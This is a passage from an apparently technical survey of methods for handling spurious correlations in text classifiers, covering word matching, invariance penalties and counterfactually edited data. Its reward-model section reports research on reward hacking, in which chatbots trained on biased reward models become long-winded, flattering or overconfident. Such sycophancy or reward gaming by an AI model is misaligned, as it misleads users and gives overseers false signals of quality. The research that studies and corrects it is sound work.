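Compression helped a lot, but only with the right number of dimensions. The artificial data had 50 hidden dimensions, and nobody knows the corresponding number for real text. Even the twins, which real datasets almost never contain, gave the wrong ranking in about a fifth of cases.

Shan and colleagues had no list of true causes for real text, so they compared classification scores instead. With 400 to 800 film reviews, their best version beat the established methods by 0.001 to 0.010 in F1, and with 1,000 reviews the differences were not significant. The words it chose looked more sensible, though. Its top positive words were "great", "love", "pleasure", "enjoy" and "hollywood", whereas a standard correlational method had "woman" among its top negative words. The gain was larger on 54 State of the Union speeches, labelled by whether the president's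 approval rating rose afterwards (0.783 against 0.724 for the best established method), but 54 speeches are far too few to separate the effects of almost 3,000 words.

### Removing one word from a sentence

Paul suggested matching texts by their overall similarity instead of a propensity score. Wang and Culotta did this with short texts, in the paper that introduced the "Spielberg" example. Their procedure has five steps:

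1. Train a simple classifier and select the words with the largest weights, between 270 and 366 for each dataset.
2. Take a sentence containing one of these words, delete the word, and keep up to five words on each side as its context.
3. Turn the context into a vector with BERT. Find the most similar context left by deleting a different word from another sentence, which must not contain the first word.
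4. Subtract the second sentence's label from the first's, counting positive as 1 and negative as −1.
5. Average these differences over all N sentences that contain the word.

In symbols, with s* as the closest match for sentence s,

τ = (1/N) × Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Two of their matches for film reviews show the calculation.

| Sentence | Closest match | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "it's refreshing to see a movie that", labelled positive | "it's rare to see a movie that", labelled negative | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
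| "smoothly under the direction of spielberg", labelled positive | "it works under the direction of kevin", labelled positive | 1 − 1 = 0 |

If most matches for "refreshing" look like the first row, τ is large, and Wang and Culotta take this as a sign that the word helps make reviews positive. If most matches for "spielberg" look like the second row, τ is near zero.

The second row makes sense, but the first is less convincing. The procedure keeps only five words after the deleted one, so both contexts stop at "that". "Rare" is not a criticism, so whatever made the second review negative probably comes later. The two sentences therefore differ in more than one word, and the difference of 2 is not the effect of replacing "refreshing" with "rare".

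A more general problem is that when the matches are poor, τ only reflects the word's correlation with the label. Suppose a word occurs in 100 sentences, 90 of them positive, so that their average label is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. If the matches are no better than random sentences from a balanced dataset, their average label is 0 and τ is 0.8, whether the word is "wonderful" or "Spielberg". Good matches for "Spielberg" would be sentences about similarly admired directors, which would also be mostly positive and would bring τ close to zero.

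### Training a classifier to judge words

Wang and Culotta noticed that some genuine and spurious words had very similar values of τ but differed in how closely their contexts matched, so they trained a second classifier, this one on words. Its inputs included τ, a version of τ based on the five closest matches, several measures of match similarity, and the word's weight in the original classifier.

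Two annotators provided the correct answers by judging whether each word would be a determining factor in the label, all else being equal. They agreed on about 96% of the words. The table reports AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random genuine word above a random spurious one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the last column, the classifier was trained on the other dataset for the same task.

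| Dataset | Texts | Spurious / genuine words | AUC, same dataset | AUC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,662 | 90 / 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 20,232 | 119 / 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 15,216 | 40 / 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets (toxicity) | 6,774 | 72 / 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but the selection is difficult because every word in it correlates strongly with a label. Transfer worked about as well as training on the same dataset, except for the Wikipedia comments. In the paper's discussion, the exception is instead a 6% fall for the tweets, which does not match the paper's table. Some errors may come from the sentence labels, because each Kindle or Wikipedia sentence inherited the label of the whole review or comment. A manual check of 500 Kindle sentences, though, found that 484 were labelled correctly.

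The classifier performed worse with only the effect estimates. For film reviews, the average similarity of a word's matches received a weight of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for τ. Similarity doesn't directly measure a word's effect on a label. It may help because words like "boring" often appear in stock phrases with close copies elsewhere in the data, while names appear in more unusual sentences. If so, the classifier partly detects the kinds of sentence in which people express opinions.

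The classifier predicts how annotators would label a word. This is useful if the annotators are right, but a high AUC does not rule out mistakes in their labels. In film reviews, the word it rated most likely to be spurious was "unintentional", yet adding that word before "laughs" can turn praise into mockery.

### Deleting the suspicious words

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and tested it on two groups of sentences. A spurious word points to the wrong label in the minority group, as when a negative review mentions Spielberg, and to the right label in the majority group.

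Removing words raised the minority group's AUC by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. In the toxicity datasets, the minority group's accuracy rose by up to 20 points for comments and 30 for tweets. But the majority group lost about 20 points of AUC in both review datasets. Because this group was larger, performance on the two groups combined gradually fell.

Deleting a misleading word helps wherever it misleads, so some gain in the minority group is inevitable. A better test is to compare the ranking with removing heavily weighted words in random order. Random order did substantially worse on film reviews, so the ranking does help identify which words to distrust. Giving up 20 points on typical reviews makes sense only if the link between the names and the verdicts is likely to weaken or reverse where the classifier will be used.

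### Generating reviews with the opposite label

The follow-up by Wang and Culotta (2020), *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, keeps every word and changes the training data instead. For each heavily weighted word, the method finds the most similar context that has another heavily weighted word and the opposite label. For example, "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" have a similarity of 0.977. If a word's best match has a similarity above 0.95, the method treats the word as causal.

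This conservative rule selected 32 words for film reviews, 27 of which annotators considered causal, and 23 words for Kindle reviews, 19 of which they considered causal. The annotators found 76 causal words among the same Kindle candidates, so the rule missed three-quarters of them.

The method then replaces each causal word with an antonym and reverses the label. The negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive one with "interesting" in place of "boring". "Free" now appears in both sentences, which weakens its association with negative reviews. The weight of "free" changed from −1.41 to −0.92.

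The table shows the accuracy of the resulting classifiers on ordinary test reviews and on versions that people had minimally edited to reverse the label.

| Causal words used | Films, ordinary | Films, edited | Kindle, ordinary | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data only) | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Chosen automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Chosen by people from heavily weighted words | 76.0% | 81.8% | 88.2% | 66.2% |
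| Chosen by people from all words | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |

Automatic selection gained 11 to 13 points on the edited reviews but lost 7 on ordinary film reviews. The loss may come from wrongly labelled training examples. These film reviews were whole paragraphs and the method had only 32 replaceable words, so it could reverse a review's label while leaving most of its praise or criticism in place. Adding reviews that people had rewritten avoided the loss, and the scores were 81.8% on ordinary film reviews and 86.9% on edited ones.

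Words chosen by people also worked better than words chosen by matching. There were only 231 heavily weighted words for these film reviews and 194 for the Kindle reviews, so a person can read through the list with little effort. Matching is more attractive when there are many datasets and a word classifier trained on one can be reused on the others.

### Estimating the size of an effect

Later studies try to estimate how much a word changes the probability of a label. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, want classifiers to give each word its true effect, which may not be zero. In their example, the rating "8/10" in a film review can mislead a classifier when the text is clearly negative but helps when the text is ambiguous.

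Their estimate has two parts:

effect = average of [g(x, 1) − g(x, 0)] + average of [α × (y − g)]

The function g predicts the label y from the rest of the text, x, and from whether the word is present (1) or absent (0). The first part is the change in the prediction when the word is added. The second corrects for g's errors, giving each text a weight α. With propensity scores, α is 1/e for texts that contain the word and −1/(1 − e) for the others. These weights are unstable when overlap is poor. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to produce α directly, by minimising the average of

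α(x, word as observed)² − 2 × [α(x, 1) − α(x, 0)]

They tested this by adding a marker with a known effect of 50 percentage points to online comments. When the rest of the comment almost determined whether the marker was present, the average error was 47 points for the BERT version with propensity scores and 1.4 points for their method. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the errors were 62 and 16 points. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) instead addresses the overlap problem by removing information about the feature from the text's vector before estimating the feature's effect.

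Bansal and Sharma estimated that, in real comments, "gay" raises the probability of a toxic label by 22 points, "racist" by 15, "black" by 13 and "guys" by 0.1. They suggest that the figures for "gay" and "black" may indicate annotator bias. That is plausible, since dialect can also affect recorded labels when it should not. But some comments use "gay" as an insult, and the word does help make those comments toxic. The estimate is an average, so it does not separate these cases from any in which annotators overreacted to a harmless comment.

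In *CausalSent*, Frees and Pollack (2025) used a similar method to study "love" in IMDb reviews. Reviews containing the word were 18.4 points more likely to be positive, but its estimated effect was only 2.9 points. A much smaller effect is believable because their examples include "falls in love", "beloved" and the film title "Love Actually", which don't necessarily express an opinion of the film under review.

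The exact figure is less reliable. Estimates from different training settings ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 points, but when Frees and Pollack planted a word such as "artichoke" with a known effect, the same training procedure was wrong by 5 to 13 points on average. Those planted effects were 25 or 50 points in either direction, and errors may be smaller for smaller effects. But without a test on a word with no effect, it is hard to tell an estimate of 2.9 points from zero. The estimates also depended heavily on the network's design. With a more complex final layer, the procedure estimated a planted effect of −25 points as +25.

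### Comparing estimates with readers' reactions

A planted word has a known effect, but it does not behave like an ordinary word. The alternative is to have people rate both versions of a real sentence, as Wang and Culotta (2018) did in *When do Words Matter?* They estimated the effect of substitutions in Airbnb descriptions, such as "boutiques" for "shops", and in tweets and Yelp reviews. Ten workers then rated each original sentence and ten others rated the altered one. They rated how desirable the neighbourhood sounded in the Airbnb descriptions, and how likely the author was to be male or female in the tweets and Yelp reviews.

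| Method | Yelp | Twitter | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching each sentence with its 30 nearest neighbours | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Best of the five methods | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The figures are correlations between the estimated effects and the workers' reactions. They are good for Yelp, weak for Twitter and close to zero for Airbnb. The Airbnb result is probably due partly to the labels, which recorded whether a neighbourhood had a lower crime rate than its city. Changing "shops" to "boutiques" does not change the crime rate, so the methods had to use a correlation between wording and crime as a substitute for readers' impressions.

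The same substitution can also have different effects in different sentences. Changing "boyfriend" to "buddy" altered the writer's perceived gender more after "my" than after "your", because "your boyfriend" reveals less about the writer. A word's effect on sentiment can even reverse. Wang and Culotta point out that "joke" is positive in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke".

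"Joke" is therefore a causal feature, but its effects could cancel out, as those of "not" can, and give a τ near zero. An annotator who had to label the word either spurious or genuine would be wrong either way. Deleting it from a word-count classifier would discard the evidence of the insult, but keeping it with a single weight would shift both sentences' scores in the same direction.

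## Making predictions invariant to a chosen attribute

Judging words one at a time does not work well for attributes such as genre or tone, which change many words at once. An alternative is to name an attribute that should not affect predictions and train the classifier to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues worked out what this requires and found that the right training method depends on whether the text or the label came first.

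### Counterfactual invariance

Changing a detail that should not matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", should leave a prediction the same. Veitch and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Let X be a text and Z the attribute, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if the attribute had had the value z and nothing else had differed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

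f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

In the example of predicting a product review's "helpful" votes, the chosen attribute is the review's sentiment, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. The method divides the text into three parts according to what affects what. It does not require anyone to specify which words belong to which part, and the examples in the table are only illustrations.

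| Part of the text | Does the attribute affect it? | Does it affect the label? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-free | No | Possibly | Facts about sizing |
| Label-free | Possibly | No | "Great" or "Bad" |
| Shared | Yes | Yes | Extra detail from an enthusiastic reviewer |

In label-to-text data, the label affects the text instead, but the text can be divided in the same way. An invariant classifier can use only the part that the attribute does not affect.

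Veitch and colleagues call the link between attribute and label purely spurious if the rest of the text adds no information about the label once we know the attribute and the attribute-free part. In the example, the link would not be purely spurious if enthusiasm led reviewers to add useful detail.

### Two conditions that usually conflict

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that every invariant classifier meets and that an analyst can test if the dataset records the attribute. They call such a condition a signature of invariance.

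| Data | Source of the link between attribute and label | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-label | Common cause, no selection | Predictions are independent of the attribute |
| Text-to-label | Selection, no common cause, and a purely spurious link | Predictions are independent of the attribute among texts with the same label |
| Label-to-text | Common cause or selection | Predictions are independent of the attribute among texts with the same label |

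A hypothetical example shows why label-to-text data need the within-label condition. Suppose 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews are positive. A classifier ignores genre and, in both genres, predicts "positive" for 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews.

Comedy: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Horror: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

The classifier treats the genres identically, but it predicts "positive" far more often for comedies because more of those reviews are positive. The gap is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.32. Eliminating this gap would require treating the genres differently or making the classifier useless.

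In the helpfulness example, where book reviews are both more positive and more often voted helpful, the within-label condition is the wrong one. A negative review with many votes is less likely to be about a book, so it probably got its votes because of its content. A good classifier that ignores sentiment would therefore score such reviews higher, on average, than positive reviews with the same number of votes, which would violate the within-label condition.

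The marginal and within-label conditions can both hold only in special cases, such as when the attribute and the label are unrelated. If the attribute is sex or race, the marginal condition matches the fairness standard called demographic parity, and the within-label condition matches equalized odds.

### Turning a condition into a penalty

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

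loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty itself is based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. In its squared form,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are predictions for texts with the attribute, and b and b′ are predictions for texts without it. The function k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2s²) is 1 when the predictions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, falling more slowly when s is larger. If every prediction in one group is 1, every prediction in the other is 0, and s is 1, then MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.79. MMD² is zero when the two distributions match. It is above zero if one group has half its predictions at 0 and half at 1 while the other has all of them at 0.5, even though the averages are equal.

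The marginal penalty compares all texts that have the attribute with all texts that lack it. The within-label penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds the results.

### Experiments with product reviews

Veitch and colleagues first added a meaningless attribute to Amazon clothing reviews by altering the endings of words like "the", much as Schrouff and colleagues did later. One ending appeared in 70% of the negative reviews and the other in 70% of the positive ones. They treated the reviews as label-to-text data, trained BERT to predict whether a review had a high star rating, and then swapped the endings in the test reviews.

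With the matching, within-label penalty, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels (about 50 of 3,699 test reviews). The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8% (about 100). Strong marginal penalties could also make predictions stable, but accuracy was then very low. Stability alone doesn't show that a classifier is good, since one that gives every review the same label is also stable.

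They then used sentiment as the attribute, with star ratings as a proxy, and set two tasks. In the text-to-label task, BERT predicted whether a review had received many helpful votes. In the label-to-text task, it predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". For the stress test, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and negative adjectives with positive ones. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to this swap in both tasks. In the label-to-text task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than using no penalty.

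Veitch and colleagues also tested the same classifiers on data with a different correlation. In training, 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones had the label "helpful" (or "Clothing"), and the test data varied these shares. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the correlation reversed, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance when 80% of the positive reviews had that label. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy under such shifts but somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data.

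Their theory predicts this. They prove that, under certain conditions, among invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss after the shift. The shift may change only the common cause or the selection, and each label must stay as common as in training.

Veitch and colleagues created the correlation in the helpfulness data artificially, by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The star rating therefore helped define the label, and no real common cause, such as the type of product, produced the link. The experiment shows that the marginal penalty can remove a link of this statistical form, but not how often real confounding takes this form.

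### Negation in MNLI

Veitch and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring correlation in MNLI, using the presence of a few negation words as the attribute. MNLI is label-to-text data, so the within-label penalty is the one that matches its causal structure. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across the six combinations of label and negation. The within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the within-label penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

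The word "not" is necessary for most contradictions that contain it, so a classifier that gave the same answer with and without the word would often be wrong. Many researchers nevertheless treat the correlation between "not" and the contradiction label as simply spurious. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) uses it as its opening example.

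Veitch and colleagues give a partial answer: the negation word only stands in for the writer's intention to use negation. A worker asked to contradict "Two dogs are running through a field" could write "The dogs are not running" or "The dogs are asleep". Invariance to the writer's intention requires only that the classifier treat these two contradictions alike, as a perfect reader would.

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the contradictions that contain negation and 80% of the others. This difference increases the within-label penalty. Training can lower the penalty either by improving the classifier on contradictions without negation, such as "The dogs are asleep", or by making it lose some of what it has learned about "not".

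The link between negation and contradiction is also hard to call purely spurious. Even when we know that a hypothesis contains negation, knowing what it negates can help predict the label. "The dogs are not running" is a contradiction, but "The dogs are not brown" is neutral. Ignoring this information reduces accuracy unless the part of the text without the attribute already determines the label.

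Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier can do worse in every setting than one that is not invariant. In their counterexample, the text consists of a single feature that is present only when the label and the attribute are both 1. For NLI, this could be an explicit denial of the premise, which appears only if the worker has to write a contradiction and chooses to use negation. A denial then always means that the label is contradiction. An invariant classifier cannot use the denial, because it would have been missing if the worker had avoided negation. The classifier has to give every text the same probability, so one that uses the denial does better in every setting. The invariant classifier is guaranteed to have the best worst-case performance only if the link between label and attribute is purely spurious and every value of the attribute occurs with more than one label.

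The MNLI experiment did not test whether deleting "not" changed the prediction when it should. Higher worst-group accuracy is good evidence that the classifier relied less on the crowdworkers' habit, but weaker evidence that it handled negation correctly.

### When the penalty is not enough

A classifier can meet the right independence condition without being invariant. As noted earlier, Fawkes and Evans proved that independence doesn't limit how often changing the attribute changes the prediction. They also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it uses nothing that the attribute affects. If the attribute affects every input, only constant functions are invariant.

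Useful invariant classifiers may be possible for text even though dialect and tone can affect nearly every word. The qualifier "almost all" allows exceptions, and language may well be one. Writers can express the same meaning in many ways, and a classifier that recovers the meaning can give the same answer even when every word is different. Fawkes and Evans leave open which models are exceptions.

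The method also needs a record of the attribute for each training text, and that record is often only a proxy. A five-star review can contain complaints, so matching predictions across star ratings is not quite the same as ignoring sentiment. Veitch and colleagues also assume that the part of a text that the attribute does not affect is linked to the attribute only through the label or the selection of examples. If careful reviewers write both more accurate and more negative reviews, for example, the penalty will suppress some of the evidence of accuracy along with the sentiment.

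### Reward models

Much of the recent work on invariance concerns reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, r. It learns from pairs of answers in which an annotator has chosen the better one, with

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to longer or more flattering answers because annotators tended to choose them, the chatbot will become long-winded or flattering.

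Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the MMD penalty to this problem. For length, they sorted answers into bins and penalised differences in scores between bins. They tried a marginal version and one that treats preferred and rejected answers separately. The second version corresponds to the within-label penalty.

In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of cases and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 93% of questions with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the marginal penalty and 20% with the within-label penalty.

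Their causal graph implies the marginal condition, but they chose where to put the phrase after they knew which answer was preferred. Correct answers therefore contained it more often overall, while among preferred answers alone the phrase had no link to the content. Label-to-text data has the same pattern, so the better result for the other penalty fits Veitch and colleagues' rule.

Another experiment also fits this account, though less clearly. It used a dataset of real human preferences, in which annotators read the answers before choosing, and this favours the marginal penalty. Wang and colleagues measured how much sex, race and age influenced the chatbot's decisions in hypothetical cases, such as who should get a kidney transplant. The average influence score was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the within-label penalty and 0.058 with the marginal penalty.

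The results on review sentiment are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that all positive reviews involved one concept, such as food, and tested whether the concept still affected the trained model's predictions. The table shows their figures averaged over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that involve the concept, and a bias of zero means the concept does not shift predictions in either direction.

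| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary | Marginal | Within-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| | Size of bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDb | Accuracy (%) | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| | Size of bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |
| | Size of bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The within-label penalty reduced bias the most on all three datasets, but on IMDb it left accuracy not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The ordinary scores are strangely low for Llama 3 8B, since simple word-count classifiers can score above 80% on film reviews. Unstable training may explain some of the differences between columns.

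### Training on ties

Instead of matching distributions, developers can train a reward model on individual pairs of answers that deserve the same score. This is closer to the original definition of invariance. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study pairs that differ only in a spurious feature and make each answer the winner half the time. If m is the difference in score, the average loss is

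−½ × [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2, so training pushes the two scores together. A pair whose scores are already equal does not change the model. Moya and colleagues therefore suggest selecting the pairs with the largest differences, and report that well-chosen ties reduce reliance on the attribute as much as a larger random set does. As with annotation artifacts, collecting more ordinary data would not help.

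Making such pairs requires knowing which feature to change. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the pair counts as a tie however much the answers differ in length or style. They combine these ties with answers that a language model has made better or worse in a specific respect, such as factual accuracy. The full method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. Using these ties relies on the reasonable assumption that style should not matter when both answers are irrelevant, but the model still has to generalize from them to relevant answers.

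### Attributes nobody has named

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that aims to work without named attributes or special pairs. CausalRM splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second predictor estimates the annotator's preference from the other part, and training changes the representation so that this predictor fails.

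To test CausalRM, researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model chose the right answer in 59.2% of test pairs, compared with 67.1% for a model with an MMD penalty aimed at the phrase and 70.6% for CausalRM. On mathematics problems, CausalRM's scores also varied less with answer length than those of the model with the MMD penalty.

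It is not obvious why this works, because the training removes anything that predicts preferences from the part that the score ignores, so a stock phrase that predicts preferences should end up in the part that the score uses. Yang and colleagues prove that the right split can be recovered, but their proof assumes data from several environments and a representation that stays stable across them, and the training objective does not enforce that stability. The experiments support the method better than the theory does.

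When training penalizes one chosen attribute, the chatbot may exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token (a word or part of a word) in a response. As they raised the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

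This penalty rewards short answers, whereas an invariance penalty only discourages the score from depending on length, so MMD might have milder side effects. But length is only partly spurious. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a longer answer can be better because it is more complete, and full invariance to length would discard that information, much as full invariance to negation would in MNLI. They also prove that one cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. They recommend training a chatbot with the corrected reward model, or using the reward model to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers along with their correctness.

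## Editing texts to see what changes the label

Matching compares existing sentences, and even the closest match usually differs in more than the word under study. An editor can instead create a match by changing only that word, for example by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review, and then ask a reader to label the result. This is a practical substitute for the intervention do(X = x), because the film's quality no longer influences whether the word appears.

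An experimenter can test one feature, such as a director's name, by changing it and collecting a new label. In most edited datasets, the editor instead receives a new label and changes as little of the text as possible to make it apply, so the editor chooses which features to change. Researchers call the original texts and their edited versions together "counterfactually augmented data".

### Rewriting reviews and sentence pairs

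The best-known datasets of this kind come from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They sampled 2,500 IMDb reviews after excluding the longest fifth, and asked two crowdworkers to revise each one so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one at random for each review.

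Some workers swapped adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others made subtler edits, such as changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" in a description of a world, or putting sarcastic quotation marks around "realistic".

For SNLI, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. In a separate task, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. About 9% of the data failed the checks. The final training set had 1,666 original pairs and four edited versions of each, 8,330 pairs in all. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise an NLI sentence. The whole study cost $10,778.

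### What an edit identifies

An accepted edit shows that its changes together altered the label of one text, in the judgement of the people who checked it, but not that every change was needed. When workers made positive reviews negative, "movie" and "film" were the words they most often removed and also the words they most often inserted, presumably because they were in phrases that the workers rewrote for other reasons.

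An edit doesn't show that the untouched words are irrelevant, because another editor might have changed those instead. Kaushik and colleagues compared two workers' edits to each review by dividing the number of positions both had changed by the number that either had changed. If each changed ten positions and four were the same, the result would be 4/16, or 25%. The actual average was 25.5%, with 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest. The workers may still have agreed completely about what a review meant, since a long review contains many opinions and there are many ways to reverse them. A single edited version therefore shows only some of the features that could change the label.

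The method also depends on the judgements of the editor, who decides which changes are necessary, and of the checker, who decides whether the new label applies. If both make the same mistake, it goes into the data. For example, an editor asked to make a harmless tweet offensive might add features of African American English, and a checker who misread the dialect as offensive would approve the edit. Dialect would then appear to be a cause of offensiveness in the edited pair.

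### Results for sentiment

The table shows the percentage accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
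| 1,707 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had given large weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which describe a film's genre, and editors usually left these in place. In the combined data, a word that stays in both versions of a review occurs equally often with each label, so it can't predict the label by itself. This happens whether or not the word matters, so the drop in its weight is not independent evidence that it is irrelevant.

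Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on original reviews with the edited passages removed. The remaining text was compatible with either verdict, yet an SVM still reached 57.8% accuracy on intact test reviews and a recurrent neural network reached 60.2%, while BERT scored 49.2%.

The best evidence for training on edited reviews comes from tests on unedited Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier, training on a mix of original and edited reviews gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of originals in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

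BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the researchers worry that a classifier might learn that "horror" signals a negative label in original reviews and a positive one in edited reviews. The Amazon and Yelp results help address this worry, because learning that distinction would not help on datasets where all the reviews are unedited.

### The hypothesis-only test after editing

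The most quoted NLI result compares hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI's original test pairs. The classifier scored 69.0% after training on 500,000 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the combined data, which had 8,300 pairs. With 8,300 ordinary pairs, it scored 60.2%, so about 9 points of the 25-point drop come from the smaller training set and 16 from the edits.

The edits have this effect because three of the five versions of each pair share a hypothesis and have three different labels. The same design explains a score that looks impossibly bad. On pairs with edited premises, the classifier trained on all of SNLI got only 15.4% right, less than half the rate expected from guessing. If it labels the original pair correctly, it must be wrong about both edited versions, because their labels are different and its answer stays the same. If it is wrong about the original, it is right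 about one of the two. Its expected accuracy is therefore

(1 − 0.69) / 2 = 15.5%

After training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, BERT, which takes both sentences as input, scored 77.8% on original pairs and 44.6% on pairs with edited premises. After training on the combined data, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. The 20-point gain on edited premises suggests that it relied more on the premise. However, the edited training and test pairs were produced by the same process, so the gain might not carry over to other data.

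### Why noise shifts weight to the wrong feature

A follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, uses a simple numerical model to explain how editing might help. Let x₁ be a causal feature, such as the opinion expressed in a review, and x₂ a non-causal one, such as genre. A hidden common cause z influences both. With every coefficient set to 1 for simplicity,

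x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃

The u terms and z are independent random quantities with variance 1. A linear regression that predicts y from x₁ and x₂ gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. Although x₂ is correlated with y, it doesn't improve the prediction once x₁ is included.

Now suppose we replace x₁ in the regression with a noisy version of it, where the noise has variance v. The weights become 3/(3 + 2v) for the noisy x₁ and v/(3 + 2v) for x₂.

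| Variance of the noise | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Approaching infinity | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The noisier the causal feature, the more weight the regression puts on the other feature as a substitute. Adding noise to x₂ partly reverses this. If v is 1 and x₂ also has noise of variance 2, the weights are 0.64 and 0.09.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a model trained on limited data represents words imperfectly, which has much the same effect as noise, even though the words themselves aren't noisy. That seems reasonable for reviews, because a classifier can easily detect the word "horror", whereas a reviewer may express an opinion through sarcasm or a long comparison.

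They interpret editing in two ways. In the first, the text causes the label, and the editor intervenes on x₁. This cuts the link between x₁ and z, so x₂ no longer correlates with the label and has zero weight, even when x₁ is noisy.

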